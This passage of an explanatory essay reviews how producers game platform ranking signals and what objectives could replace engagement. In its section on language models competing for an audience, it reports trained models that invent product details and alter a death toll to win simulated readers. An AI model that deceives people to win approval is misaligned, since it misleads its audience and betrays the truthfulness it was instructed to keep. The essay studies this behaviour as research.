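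The average depends heavily on the method. Dividing the six extra minutes by the 456 extra engagements gives 0.8 seconds per engagement, about a tenth of the detailed model's estimate. The simple division gives most weight to the accounts that gained the most engagement, while the detailed model weights every user equally. Boosted users were also likely to gain followers, which may explain some of the effect. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no sign that this biased their estimates, but they couldn't rule it out.

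The effect of the boost can't be scaled up to a whole platform, because multiplying everyone's score by 16 would leave the ranking unchanged. The experiment avoided most of this problem by boosting only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users. Mummalaneni and colleagues argue that the effect of a single engagement, unlike the effect of the boost, still holds when other people's exposure changes.

The main limitation of this evidence on gaming is that Twitter boosted all of a user's tweets, regardless of content. The experiment therefore shows that engagement can make people post more, but not that it changes the kind of content they post.

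William Brady and colleagues studied moral outrage on Twitter in a 2021 article in *Science Advances*. They analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported a causal link. But people also matched the level of outrage in their own networks, and those in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, were less sensitive to likes and shares. Changing the signal might therefore do little, at least at first, in groups where outrage is already the norm. The study did not measure how much readers enjoyed the tweets.

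### A threshold in YouTube's advertising rules

Professional producers have more to gain from studying the rules than most Twitter users do. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, examined how German YouTubers reacted to a rule that allowed only one advertising break in videos shorter than ten minutes but any number in longer ones. Few YouTubers knew about the rule until November 2015, when a new YouTube editing tool made it obvious.

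Many producers then started making videos just over ten minutes long. Before the change, the distribution of video lengths was smooth around the ten-minute mark. Afterwards, it had a clear jump there among channels whose videos had typically been a little shorter. This is strong evidence that producers were responding to the rule, because a general taste for longer videos would give them no reason to stop just past ten minutes.

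Kerkhof also asked whether the chance to show more advertising changed what YouTubers made videos about. Comparing channels that lengthened their videos with channels that didn't could mislead, since YouTubers who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and choose popular subjects. The study therefore used each channel's typical video length before November 2015. A channel with nine-minute videos could pass the threshold more easily than one with three-minute videos, and YouTubers hadn't chosen those earlier lengths with the threshold in mind.

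The analysis compared 2,513 YouTubers who made noticeably more videos of ten to fourteen minutes after the change with 8,086 who did not. It classed a video as mainstream if it had a keyword in the top 1% by views in its category that month. Being able to include more advertising breaks lowered the probability that a video was mainstream by about 20 percentage points, roughly half its starting level. The journal version (Kerkhof, 2024) reports a fall of the same size.

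The likely reason is competition. Viewers dislike advertising, and those watching a mainstream video can easily find a similar one with less of it. A YouTuber with a niche subject can show more advertising without losing as many viewers. In support of this explanation, Kerkhof found that commenters on the affected channels came to write more comments each, on average, which suggests more loyal audiences. The YouTubers chose their own keywords, so some of the measured change could be in how they labelled their videos, but the comments suggest that their audiences changed too.

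The effect kept growing over the 15 months of data after the new tool appeared, so a test lasting a few weeks would have missed most of it. The effect was concentrated among channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more advertising revenue to gain.

It is less clear whether viewers benefited. They got a wider choice of subjects, and the affected YouTubers uploaded about two more videos a month. But Kerkhof also reports that videos with more advertising breaks got more views and relatively fewer likes. Viewers may have disliked the advertising, the new content or both. The study concerns a change in what producers could earn, not in the signal YouTube used to rank videos.

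### Two changes to the ranking signal

YouTube changed its ranking signal from clicks to watch time in 2012. The company said at the time that its old approach had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching. The change is well documented, but its effect on producers is harder to establish.

Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* attributes longer videos to the ranking. One of its sources, an executive at a digital video network, called 10 to 16 minutes the "sweet spot". That range starts at the length where the advertising restriction ended, so producers may have been responding to that restriction rather than to the ranking.

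In Kerkhof's data, the advertising rule explains the jump at ten minutes better than YouTube's reward for watch time does. By November 2015 YouTube had favoured watch time for about three years, yet the channels in the sample still showed no such jump. After the new tool appeared, the share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes rose on channels that carried advertising but not on those without it. A reward for watch time would have applied to both. Watch time may still have made videos longer in general, which this comparison wasn't designed to detect.

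In January 2018 Facebook changed its signal, announcing that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially posts that started conversations between friends and family. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, Facebook's own researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change.

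This is better evidence of motive than a trend in the posts would be, because the producers explained why they had changed. But the figure was the party's own estimate, and a party that campaigns negatively has an interest in blaming the platform. Political events could also have made its posts more negative. A stronger test would compare the same parties' posts on Facebook and on a site whose ranking hadn't changed. If negativity rose on both, the algorithm would be a less likely cause, although its effect would be hard to see if parties posted the same messages on every site.

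### Language models that compete for an audience

Producers can now use language models to write and revise their content, and researchers can train such models much faster than human producers change their habits. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience in three tasks:

- writing sales pitches for electronic goods from product descriptions,
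- writing campaign statements for election candidates from their biographies,
- writing social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. In the more successful of two training methods, the first model learned to produce the message the majority chose and to predict the explanations. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained versions on new items. GPT-4o checked all the messages for problems such as claims that the source material didn't support.

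In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one. The arrows show the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: problem messages | Llama: gain | Llama: problem messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
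| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80.

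The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation given in the paper's summary is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell on the same task. For sales and elections, the summary pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods, so the rows above better show how gains and harms occur together.

Increases in misleading claims don't always closely match increases in wins. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more contests, so some of the harm could come from the extra training itself rather than from pressure to win. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would help separate these causes.

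El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. On average, misrepresentation still increased by 18% of its initial level and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in the election task showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results for misrepresentation and populist language are therefore more robust than the other two.

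The study shows how gaming can arise without anyone planning it. The simulated audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them, so it couldn't penalise invented details. A human buyer might recognise that a detail was false, or find out when the product arrived. The models also learned from only one round of choices, without a rival that kept adapting to them, so the results show how a producer responds to an audience but not what an equilibrium would look like.

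### Rewriting documents towards a ranking

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a whole collection of documents changes over time under generative engine optimisation, in which producers rewrite their pages so that AI systems will use them in answers. The ranking signal was a language model's judgement of which documents best served a query.

They ran the simulation in six domains, with 20 queries in each and between five and ten documents per query. Each of the 20 rounds had the same steps:

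1. One language model ranked the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and use of quotations, and picked the five that best distinguished them.
3. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average.

Every five rounds, a third language model scored the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues then calculated the correlation between a document's quality score and its closeness to the winners' features. The table gives averages over five runs.

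| Domain | Correlation, start | Correlation, end | Quality, start | Quality, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation had fallen by the end in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality barely changed in most of them, rose in retail and fell most in books. The correlation can fall even when quality stays the same. For example, if good documents have more headings and poor ones then add headings too, headings become a worse guide to quality. A recommender that relied on them would pick less well from an equally good catalogue. In the earlier example of four videos, the correlation stayed at 0.86 while every video became less enjoyable. A platform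 therefore needs to track the level of enjoyment as well as its correlation with the signal.

To check whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect, Gao and colleagues ran a version with randomly chosen targets in three domains. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when documents moved towards the winners. This suggests that the ranking mattered, although the debate comparison is weak because its random version started with almost no correlation to lose (0.009).

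The decline was uneven. In news, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, above its starting level, and then dropped to 0.060 by round 20. If the simulation had stopped five rounds earlier, the result for news would have been an increase instead of a decline. All the correlations were weak from the start, and the 25 features may omit factors that affect both ranking and quality.

The producers in this simulation had limited ways to game the ranking. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the facts and not invent any, and the simulation rejected rewrites that changed a document's length by more than half. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in only 3.4%. The rewriting model also followed the same instructions throughout, whereas El and Zou's models learned from whatever had won. These limits may help explain why quality held up, since a producer willing to invent facts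 could have done more damage.

### What simulated audiences can establish

Measuring the adapted loss requires starting two copies of a catalogue from the same point, rewarding producers differently in each and comparing the results, which a simulation can do. Neither of these studies included producers rewarded for enjoyment or a stand-in for it. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, and Gao and colleagues compared the ranking's targets with random targets. Both studies show that optimising for a signal can change content, but they don't estimate how much better the content would have been under another objective.

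Some evidence suggests that simulated audiences predict people's choices. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, a gain of 6.2 points over an even split and close to the 5.9 points in the simulation. But this test measures the appeal of the description, much as a click measures the appeal of a title, so it can't show whether people would be satisfied with the product.

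Simulated judges of quality may be unreliable for measuring small changes. Gao and colleagues had three people score 60 documents and found a correlation of 0.58 between the human and automated scores. That is high enough to detect large differences between documents, but most of the changes in average quality were below 0.1 points on a five-point scale. A judge that slightly favoured a feature the rewriting added, such as bullet points, could produce a change of that size.

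Accuracy, completeness and usefulness also differ from enjoyment. A language model simulating a viewer doesn't give up an evening to watch or regret it the next day, so researchers can't use its answers to measure how much a viewer would have valued spending that time another way. They could use simulations to find signals that are easy to game, then measure enjoyment with real people.

### What a decisive study would need

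The cleanest design would randomise whole communities, each with its own producers and viewers. On a large video site, these might be language communities. The platform would rank by engagement in some and by surveyed enjoyment in others, and tell producers which rule applied. If 30% of a producer's audience were in a community with the other rule, the producer's incentives would be mixed and the study would probably understate the difference between the rules' effects.

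Within each community, the platform could show a small random group of viewers the other ranking. This would separate the two parts of the adapted loss. Suppose producers have adapted, and viewers report these levels of enjoyment, in points above their best alternative use of the time:

| Communities | Viewers see ranking by engagement | Viewers see ranking by enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Producers adapted to engagement | 4.0 | 4.5 |
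| Producers adapted to enjoyment | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The adapted loss is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2 points. Poor selection accounts for 0.5 points (4.5 − 4.0), and the different catalogue accounts for the other 1.5 (6.0 − 4.5). The group that sees the other ranking has to be small, perhaps 2% of viewers, or producers would start making content for it too.

Such a study would need many communities, even if each one had many viewers. If average enjoyment varied between communities with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, ten communities under each rule would give a standard error of about 0.22 points for the difference between the rules. The study would easily detect a loss of 2 points but could miss one of 0.3. Measuring enjoyment in every community beforehand would make the estimate more precise.

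The study would also have to run for a year or more, given how long the German YouTubers took to adjust, and track which producers joined or left. If ranking by enjoyment drove out the producers who exaggerated most, the average video could improve without any individual producer changing what they made. The outcome survey should also differ from the one used for ranking. Otherwise producers could learn to raise their scores on the ranking survey, for instance by asking viewers for a good rating, and researchers would mistake the higher scores for greater enjoyment.

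## Choosing a better objective

A designer can't wait for a study of that scale before deciding what to rank by. The easiest change is to reweight the signals the platform already records. Other options need new data or more help from users, and producers would adapt to each differently.

### Weighting existing signals

Staff usually set the weights by hand, guided by A/B tests, surveys and judgement. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Its own staff later found that the weight on the angry reaction had increased misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, recount this episode and propose three criteria for judging a signal:

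- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely users are to react in this way to an item they value on reflection than to one they value less.
- Noise is the error in the platform's predictions of the signal, which tends to be larger when data are scarce.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs producers to raise the signal by manipulation.

In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's ranking, and the value of each item is fixed. If signal $j$ has value-faithfulness $\text{VF}_j$ and its predictions have variance $\sigma_j^2$, the weights most likely to put the better item first are

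$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The criteria can conflict. Suppose a like is twice as value-faithful as a click (2 versus 1), but predictions of likes have eight times the variance (8 versus 1) because likes are rarer. The formula gives likes a quarter of the weight of clicks, so clicks get 80% of the total. Suppose also that likes cost four times as much to manipulate, and that the top place is worth 1 to a producer. The model then gives these results:

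| Share of weight on clicks | Chance that the better item ranks first | Each producer's spending on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 0.024 |
| 80% | 81% | 0.013 |
| 33% | 73% | 0.002 |
| 0% | 69% | 0.001 |

The weights in the third row are based on value-faithfulness alone. They serve the user worse than using clicks alone, because they add too much noise from the predictions of likes. But producers waste much less effort under them than under the weights that are best for the user.

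In this model, strategy-robustness does not affect which weights are best for the user. Both producers manipulate equally, so their efforts cancel out and the ranking stays the same. This result assumes that manipulation leaves the items unchanged. If each unit of effort spent on raising clicks also made a video 1 point less enjoyable, and seeing the better video were worth 1 point, the weights in the second row would give the user 0.65 points and those in the third row 0.69. A platform whose producers exaggerate titles should therefore give clicks less weight than the formula suggests.

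Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017, using six reactions. They counted a "love" as one unit of value and valued the other reactions by their correlation with it. They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. The formula's weights produced more value than either Facebook's actual weights or weights based on value-faithfulness alone. They also promoted better-quality websites and less misinformation, though the formula had targeted neither.

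The test used existing links, so it measured only the fixed-catalogue effect. Its results also depend on "love" being a good measure of value. Producers who learned that "love" had a high weight could post more sentimental stories to attract it. The gain in website quality is somewhat reassuring, since a ranking that favours poor websites would probably encourage more of them.

### Inferring value from several behaviours

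A weighted sum counts each behaviour separately, but a click followed by a long read suggests something different from a click followed by a complaint. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and uses everything the user did with the recommendation to estimate the probability that they valued it.

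The method needs an anchor, which is one behaviour whose relationship to value the designer is willing to assume. In the application to Twitter's recommended notifications, the anchor was clicking "See less often", on the assumption that nobody clicks this on a notification they value.

A simple version shows how the anchor gives meaning to other behaviours. Suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 1% of them. All these complaints must concern the half that users don't value, so the complaint rate there is 2%. If people who retweet complain only 0.2% of the time, a tenth of that rate, then about 10% of them did not value the notification and 90% did. In general,

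$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{complaint} \mid \text{not valued})}$$

This version fails if a behaviour makes complaints more likely. People often open a notification to see what it is before complaining about it. If those who open one complain 3% of the time, the formula gives a 150% chance that they didn't value it. When the researchers ignored such links between behaviours, most of their estimates of value were negative, and they had to set the negative ones to zero.

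The full method therefore includes a map of which behaviours lead to which others. It makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of a complaint depends on whether they valued the item.
- The complaint does not influence any of the other behaviours in the model.
- Once a user has complained, whatever led up to the complaint reveals nothing more about value.

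It also needs to know how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. To estimate this, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

These assumptions affect the estimate. Suppose users open 10% of random notifications and 20% of chosen ones. The assumptions then imply that users open 30% of the notifications they value, and that a notification they open has a 75% chance of being one they value. If users valued a fifth of the random notifications, that chance would be 92%. Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic, and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may get more clicks for reasons other than value.

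They fitted the model to three days of Twitter data. The table shows the estimated probability of value after each behaviour, with and without a link between opening a notification and complaining about it.

| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
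| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Without the link, most behaviours appeared to lower the probability of value below the 0.5 assumed at the start. The full model also learned from combinations of behaviours. Long use of the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.906), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app (0.641).

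The estimate for replies is plausible but needs an independent check. Epstein and colleagues' study of X found that replies matched people's values much less well than likes did, although it covered a different part of the site and used a different measure. Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend checking the estimates against surveys and watching whether users complain more or leave, but they tested only whether the relationships within the model made sense. Their study therefore doesn't show that ranking by these estimates would increase enjoyment.

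Refitting the model as behaviour changes gives the platform some protection against gaming. If producers begged for retweets and the complaint rate among retweeters rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, the simple formula would lower the estimated value of a retweet from 90% to 70%. But producers could also make moreish content that people regret without complaining. Rivals could also organise false complaints, and the damage would depend on how heavily the platform weighted complaints. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a predicted report cancelled out 468 predicted likes.

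### Survey answers and quality ratings

A survey can measure what users think on reflection more directly, but most users never answer one. Platforms therefore use the answers they get to train a model that predicts how any user would answer about any item. They then include this prediction in the ranking score, as they do with predicted clicks. Jonathan Stray describes this approach in an interview by Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Stray also co-wrote *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) with Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, and others. This review is based on the workshop of platform staff and academics mentioned earlier.

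Predictions based on few survey answers are noisy. Suppose a survey answer is four times as value-faithful as a click, but the platform has a hundred clicks for every answer. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the formula for weights gives the survey prediction only 4% of the weight it gives the click prediction. The platform could survey more people, or it could let the survey model reuse what the click model has learned about users and items. The second option requires fewer new answers but may carry over the click model's errors.

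Producers can game a model that predicts satisfaction, raising its predictions without making viewers any more satisfied. Suppose 40% of viewers finish a video, and 80% of those who finish are satisfied, compared with 30% of those who don't, so 50% of all viewers are satisfied. If a cliffhanger raises the share who finish to 60% but leaves overall satisfaction unchanged, a model that relies on finishing will predict that 60% are satisfied. The platform could detect the error only by surveying viewers again.

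Some platforms also predict an item's quality regardless of who sees it. In the 2024 interview, Stray gave several examples:

- Google pays people to rate search results according to detailed guidelines.
- YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalist or authoritative.
- LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice.
- Facebook has used scores from professional raters.

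A recommender can use quality ratings to penalise popular clickbait, but the ratings don't show which good item suits a particular user. Producers can also imitate the features that raters look for, such as a serious tone.

Facebook's own experiments are the best evidence that such measures help the platform. In 2019 it removed the quality terms from some users' feeds, and those users spent less time on the platform. Iyer said that measures like these reduce engagement at first and that the benefit took two years to appear. The results come from leaked documents, so Facebook did not select them for publicity, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Spending less time on the platform is also only indirect evidence that users enjoyed it less.

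The review also considers whether different kinds of people react well to an item. An article that both Republicans and Democrats like is often better than one that only one side likes. Ranking by this signal makes it harder to gain exposure by provoking one side, but it could disadvantage good work meant for a small audience. Facebook made a narrower change, removing some engagement terms, probably those for reshares and comments, from its ranking of political posts. Two other platforms told the workshop that they had done the same.

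Reactions nevertheless remain central to ranking on X, as its published weights show.

### Return visits

A platform can measure return visits for every user without a survey. Ranking content by return visits would penalise items that hold people for an evening but put them off coming back. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models visits as becoming more frequent when the value of the content exceeds a threshold and less frequent when it falls short. Interest also declines during extended use, so a break can help sustain engagement.

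But habit and temptation bring people back too. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal and colleagues, aims to separate utility from engagement with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen. Any such method works only if value and temptation affect the timing of visits differently. For example, if temptation brings people back within hours and value brings them back over weeks, the platform can tell them apart. But if a habit lasts for months, the platform may mistake it for value.

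The period over which an objective measures retention can change which feed scores higher. Suppose 60% of users return the day after seeing feed A and 50% are still active a month later. For feed B, which is full of cliffhangers, the figures are 70% and 40%. B scores higher on next-day retention, but A scores higher after a month. Producers could game either measure with serials that withhold the ending, but it is harder to keep users coming back this way for a month.

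A longer period also makes it harder to tell how much each item contributed to a user's return. If about half of users return, a platform needs roughly two million viewers per video for a difference of 0.1 percentage points between two videos' return rates to be twice its standard error. Return visits are therefore more useful for choosing between ranking rules than for scoring single videos.

### Letting users correct the recommender

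Users already try to teach recommenders by skipping what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead a user must look for skipping to be worthwhile. In its model, the platform can offer tempting content, which holds people longer, or rewarding content, which a particular user values more. If the user always watches the tempting content, an engagement-maximising platform has no reason to offer anything else.

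Let a tempting item give the user a reward of $r_a$ and a rewarding one $r_b$. Refusing a tempting item costs her $r_a$ now but brings better recommendations later. When other users' behaviour makes tempting content the strong default, refusing pays only if the number of items she effectively plans for is greater than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

She has to look more than five items ahead when the rewards are 0.8 and 1, and ten ahead when they are 0.9 and 1, so the users who would gain least per item also need the most foresight. The formula assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and learns her type from a single refusal. If the algorithm needed three refusals, the same reasoning would raise the horizon in the first example from 5 to about 14.

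A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier. Suppose tempting content holds people twice as long, and pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 0.1. She can press it and still watch the tempting item nearly half the time, so she gives up less while teaching the algorithm. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5 items.

According to Hendrix's interview with Stray, most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users. People use the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts more often, because it is visible on every post and removes the post at once. Clicking it also gives the platform easily collected data that correlate strongly with survey answers. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people control a recommender in natural language, so they could make requests that a button can't express, such as shorter science videos on weekdays. Producers would then have a reason to label their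 work to match popular requests.

### When users act together

Users can also change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, models campaigns in which people deliberately engage with content they believe an algorithm suppresses. In an online survey of 100 users by the same researchers, 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds by choosing what to engage with or avoid.

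The recommender in the model finds patterns of taste in everyone's ratings and discards those that are too weak. Suppose 100 people give a popular book a rating of 1, nine others give a niche book a rating of 1, and all other ratings are zero. The strength of a pattern, its singular value, is then the square root of the number of fans, so the popular taste has a strength of 10 and the niche taste has a strength of 3. If the recommender ignores patterns of strength 4 or less, it recommends the popular book to everyone.

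Suppose 50 of the popular book's fans also rate the niche book 0.8. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to 4.6, so the recommender keeps it and the nine niche fans get their book. The popular book's fans still get theirs because they rate it higher. If all 100 did so, the two books would look like a single taste, the strength would fall to 2.3, and the campaign would fail.

An engagement-maximising platform also gains from a successful campaign. In the example, the 50 participants add 40 points of engagement. But the model omits the time they spend on a book they don't enjoy, so it overstates the gain in welfare.

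The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site for readers, using a language model as the recommender. They altered the records of 80% of the users who should have been recommended one of the 30 most popular books, so that these users appeared to support ten less popular authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended each author's books to between 7% and 58% of the test users who liked them. Afterwards, it recommended them to at least 90% of those users for every author, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. However, each author had only 10 to 26 such test users, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

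Producers could use the same method to promote poor content with fake accounts. A platform that makes its ranking easy for campaigns to influence therefore also has to detect fake engagement, and it may need more than the ratings to tell fake accounts from a real campaign.

### Paternalism, revenue and gaming

An objective based on reflection can put less weight on what people choose in the moment. Some users will object that a platform shouldn't decide which of their choices count. Iyer replies that ranking by engagement is also a choice, but that doesn't justify any particular alternative, since somebody still has to write the survey question or pick the anchor. The objection is weakest when users choose the objective themselves. A platform could let people try two rankings for a month each and then keep the one they prefer, which would also provide evidence about what people choose in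 advance.

Revenue is a more practical obstacle. Suppose a new objective lowers revenue by 2% for two years and raises it by 3% in every year after that. The change pays off if the platform values a dollar earned in any year at more than about 63 cents earned the year before. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue sees only the loss. The later gain may also never come, particularly if users have few alternatives to the platform. A commercial platform might then not adopt the better objective voluntarily, because it would lose money by doing so.

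Producers will also try to game whatever measure replaces engagement, so a platform should compare the new measure with the old one rather than expect it to be immune. In the cost-weighted test, rewarding clicks gave a total of −0.25 for one producer. Suppose the platform ranks by survey answers instead, and that producer can ask viewers for a good rating. Each unit of asking raises the signal as much as a unit of quality effort, costs half as much and lowers enjoyment by 0.1 points. Quality effort then contributes 0.25 to the total and asking contributes −0.05, which gives +0.20, so ranking by the survey improves the videos even though the producer games it. Changing producers' pay or removing the worst offenders may help further, but both still depend on what the platform measures.

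### A checklist for a proposed objective

Before producers respond:

1. Write down which meaning of enjoyment the objective should serve, and who might reasonably prefer another.
2. Rank existing content by the old and new objectives, and survey people about whole sessions as well as single items. Include people who have stopped visiting.
3. Check how noisy the predictions are, especially for small groups of users and new items.
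4. List the cheapest ways to raise each signal and apply the cost-weighted test. Then pay some producers to raise their scores and ask viewers what they think of the results.
5. Estimate which audiences would no longer have anyone making content for them.

After producers respond:

6. Compare whole communities under the old and new objectives, for a year or more if possible.
7. Check predicted satisfaction against a separate survey that never feeds into the ranking.
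8. Track the level of enjoyment as well as its correlation with the signal, and record which producers join and leave.
9. Decide in advance how large a fall in enjoyment would lead the platform to withdraw the objective, and who has the authority to do it.
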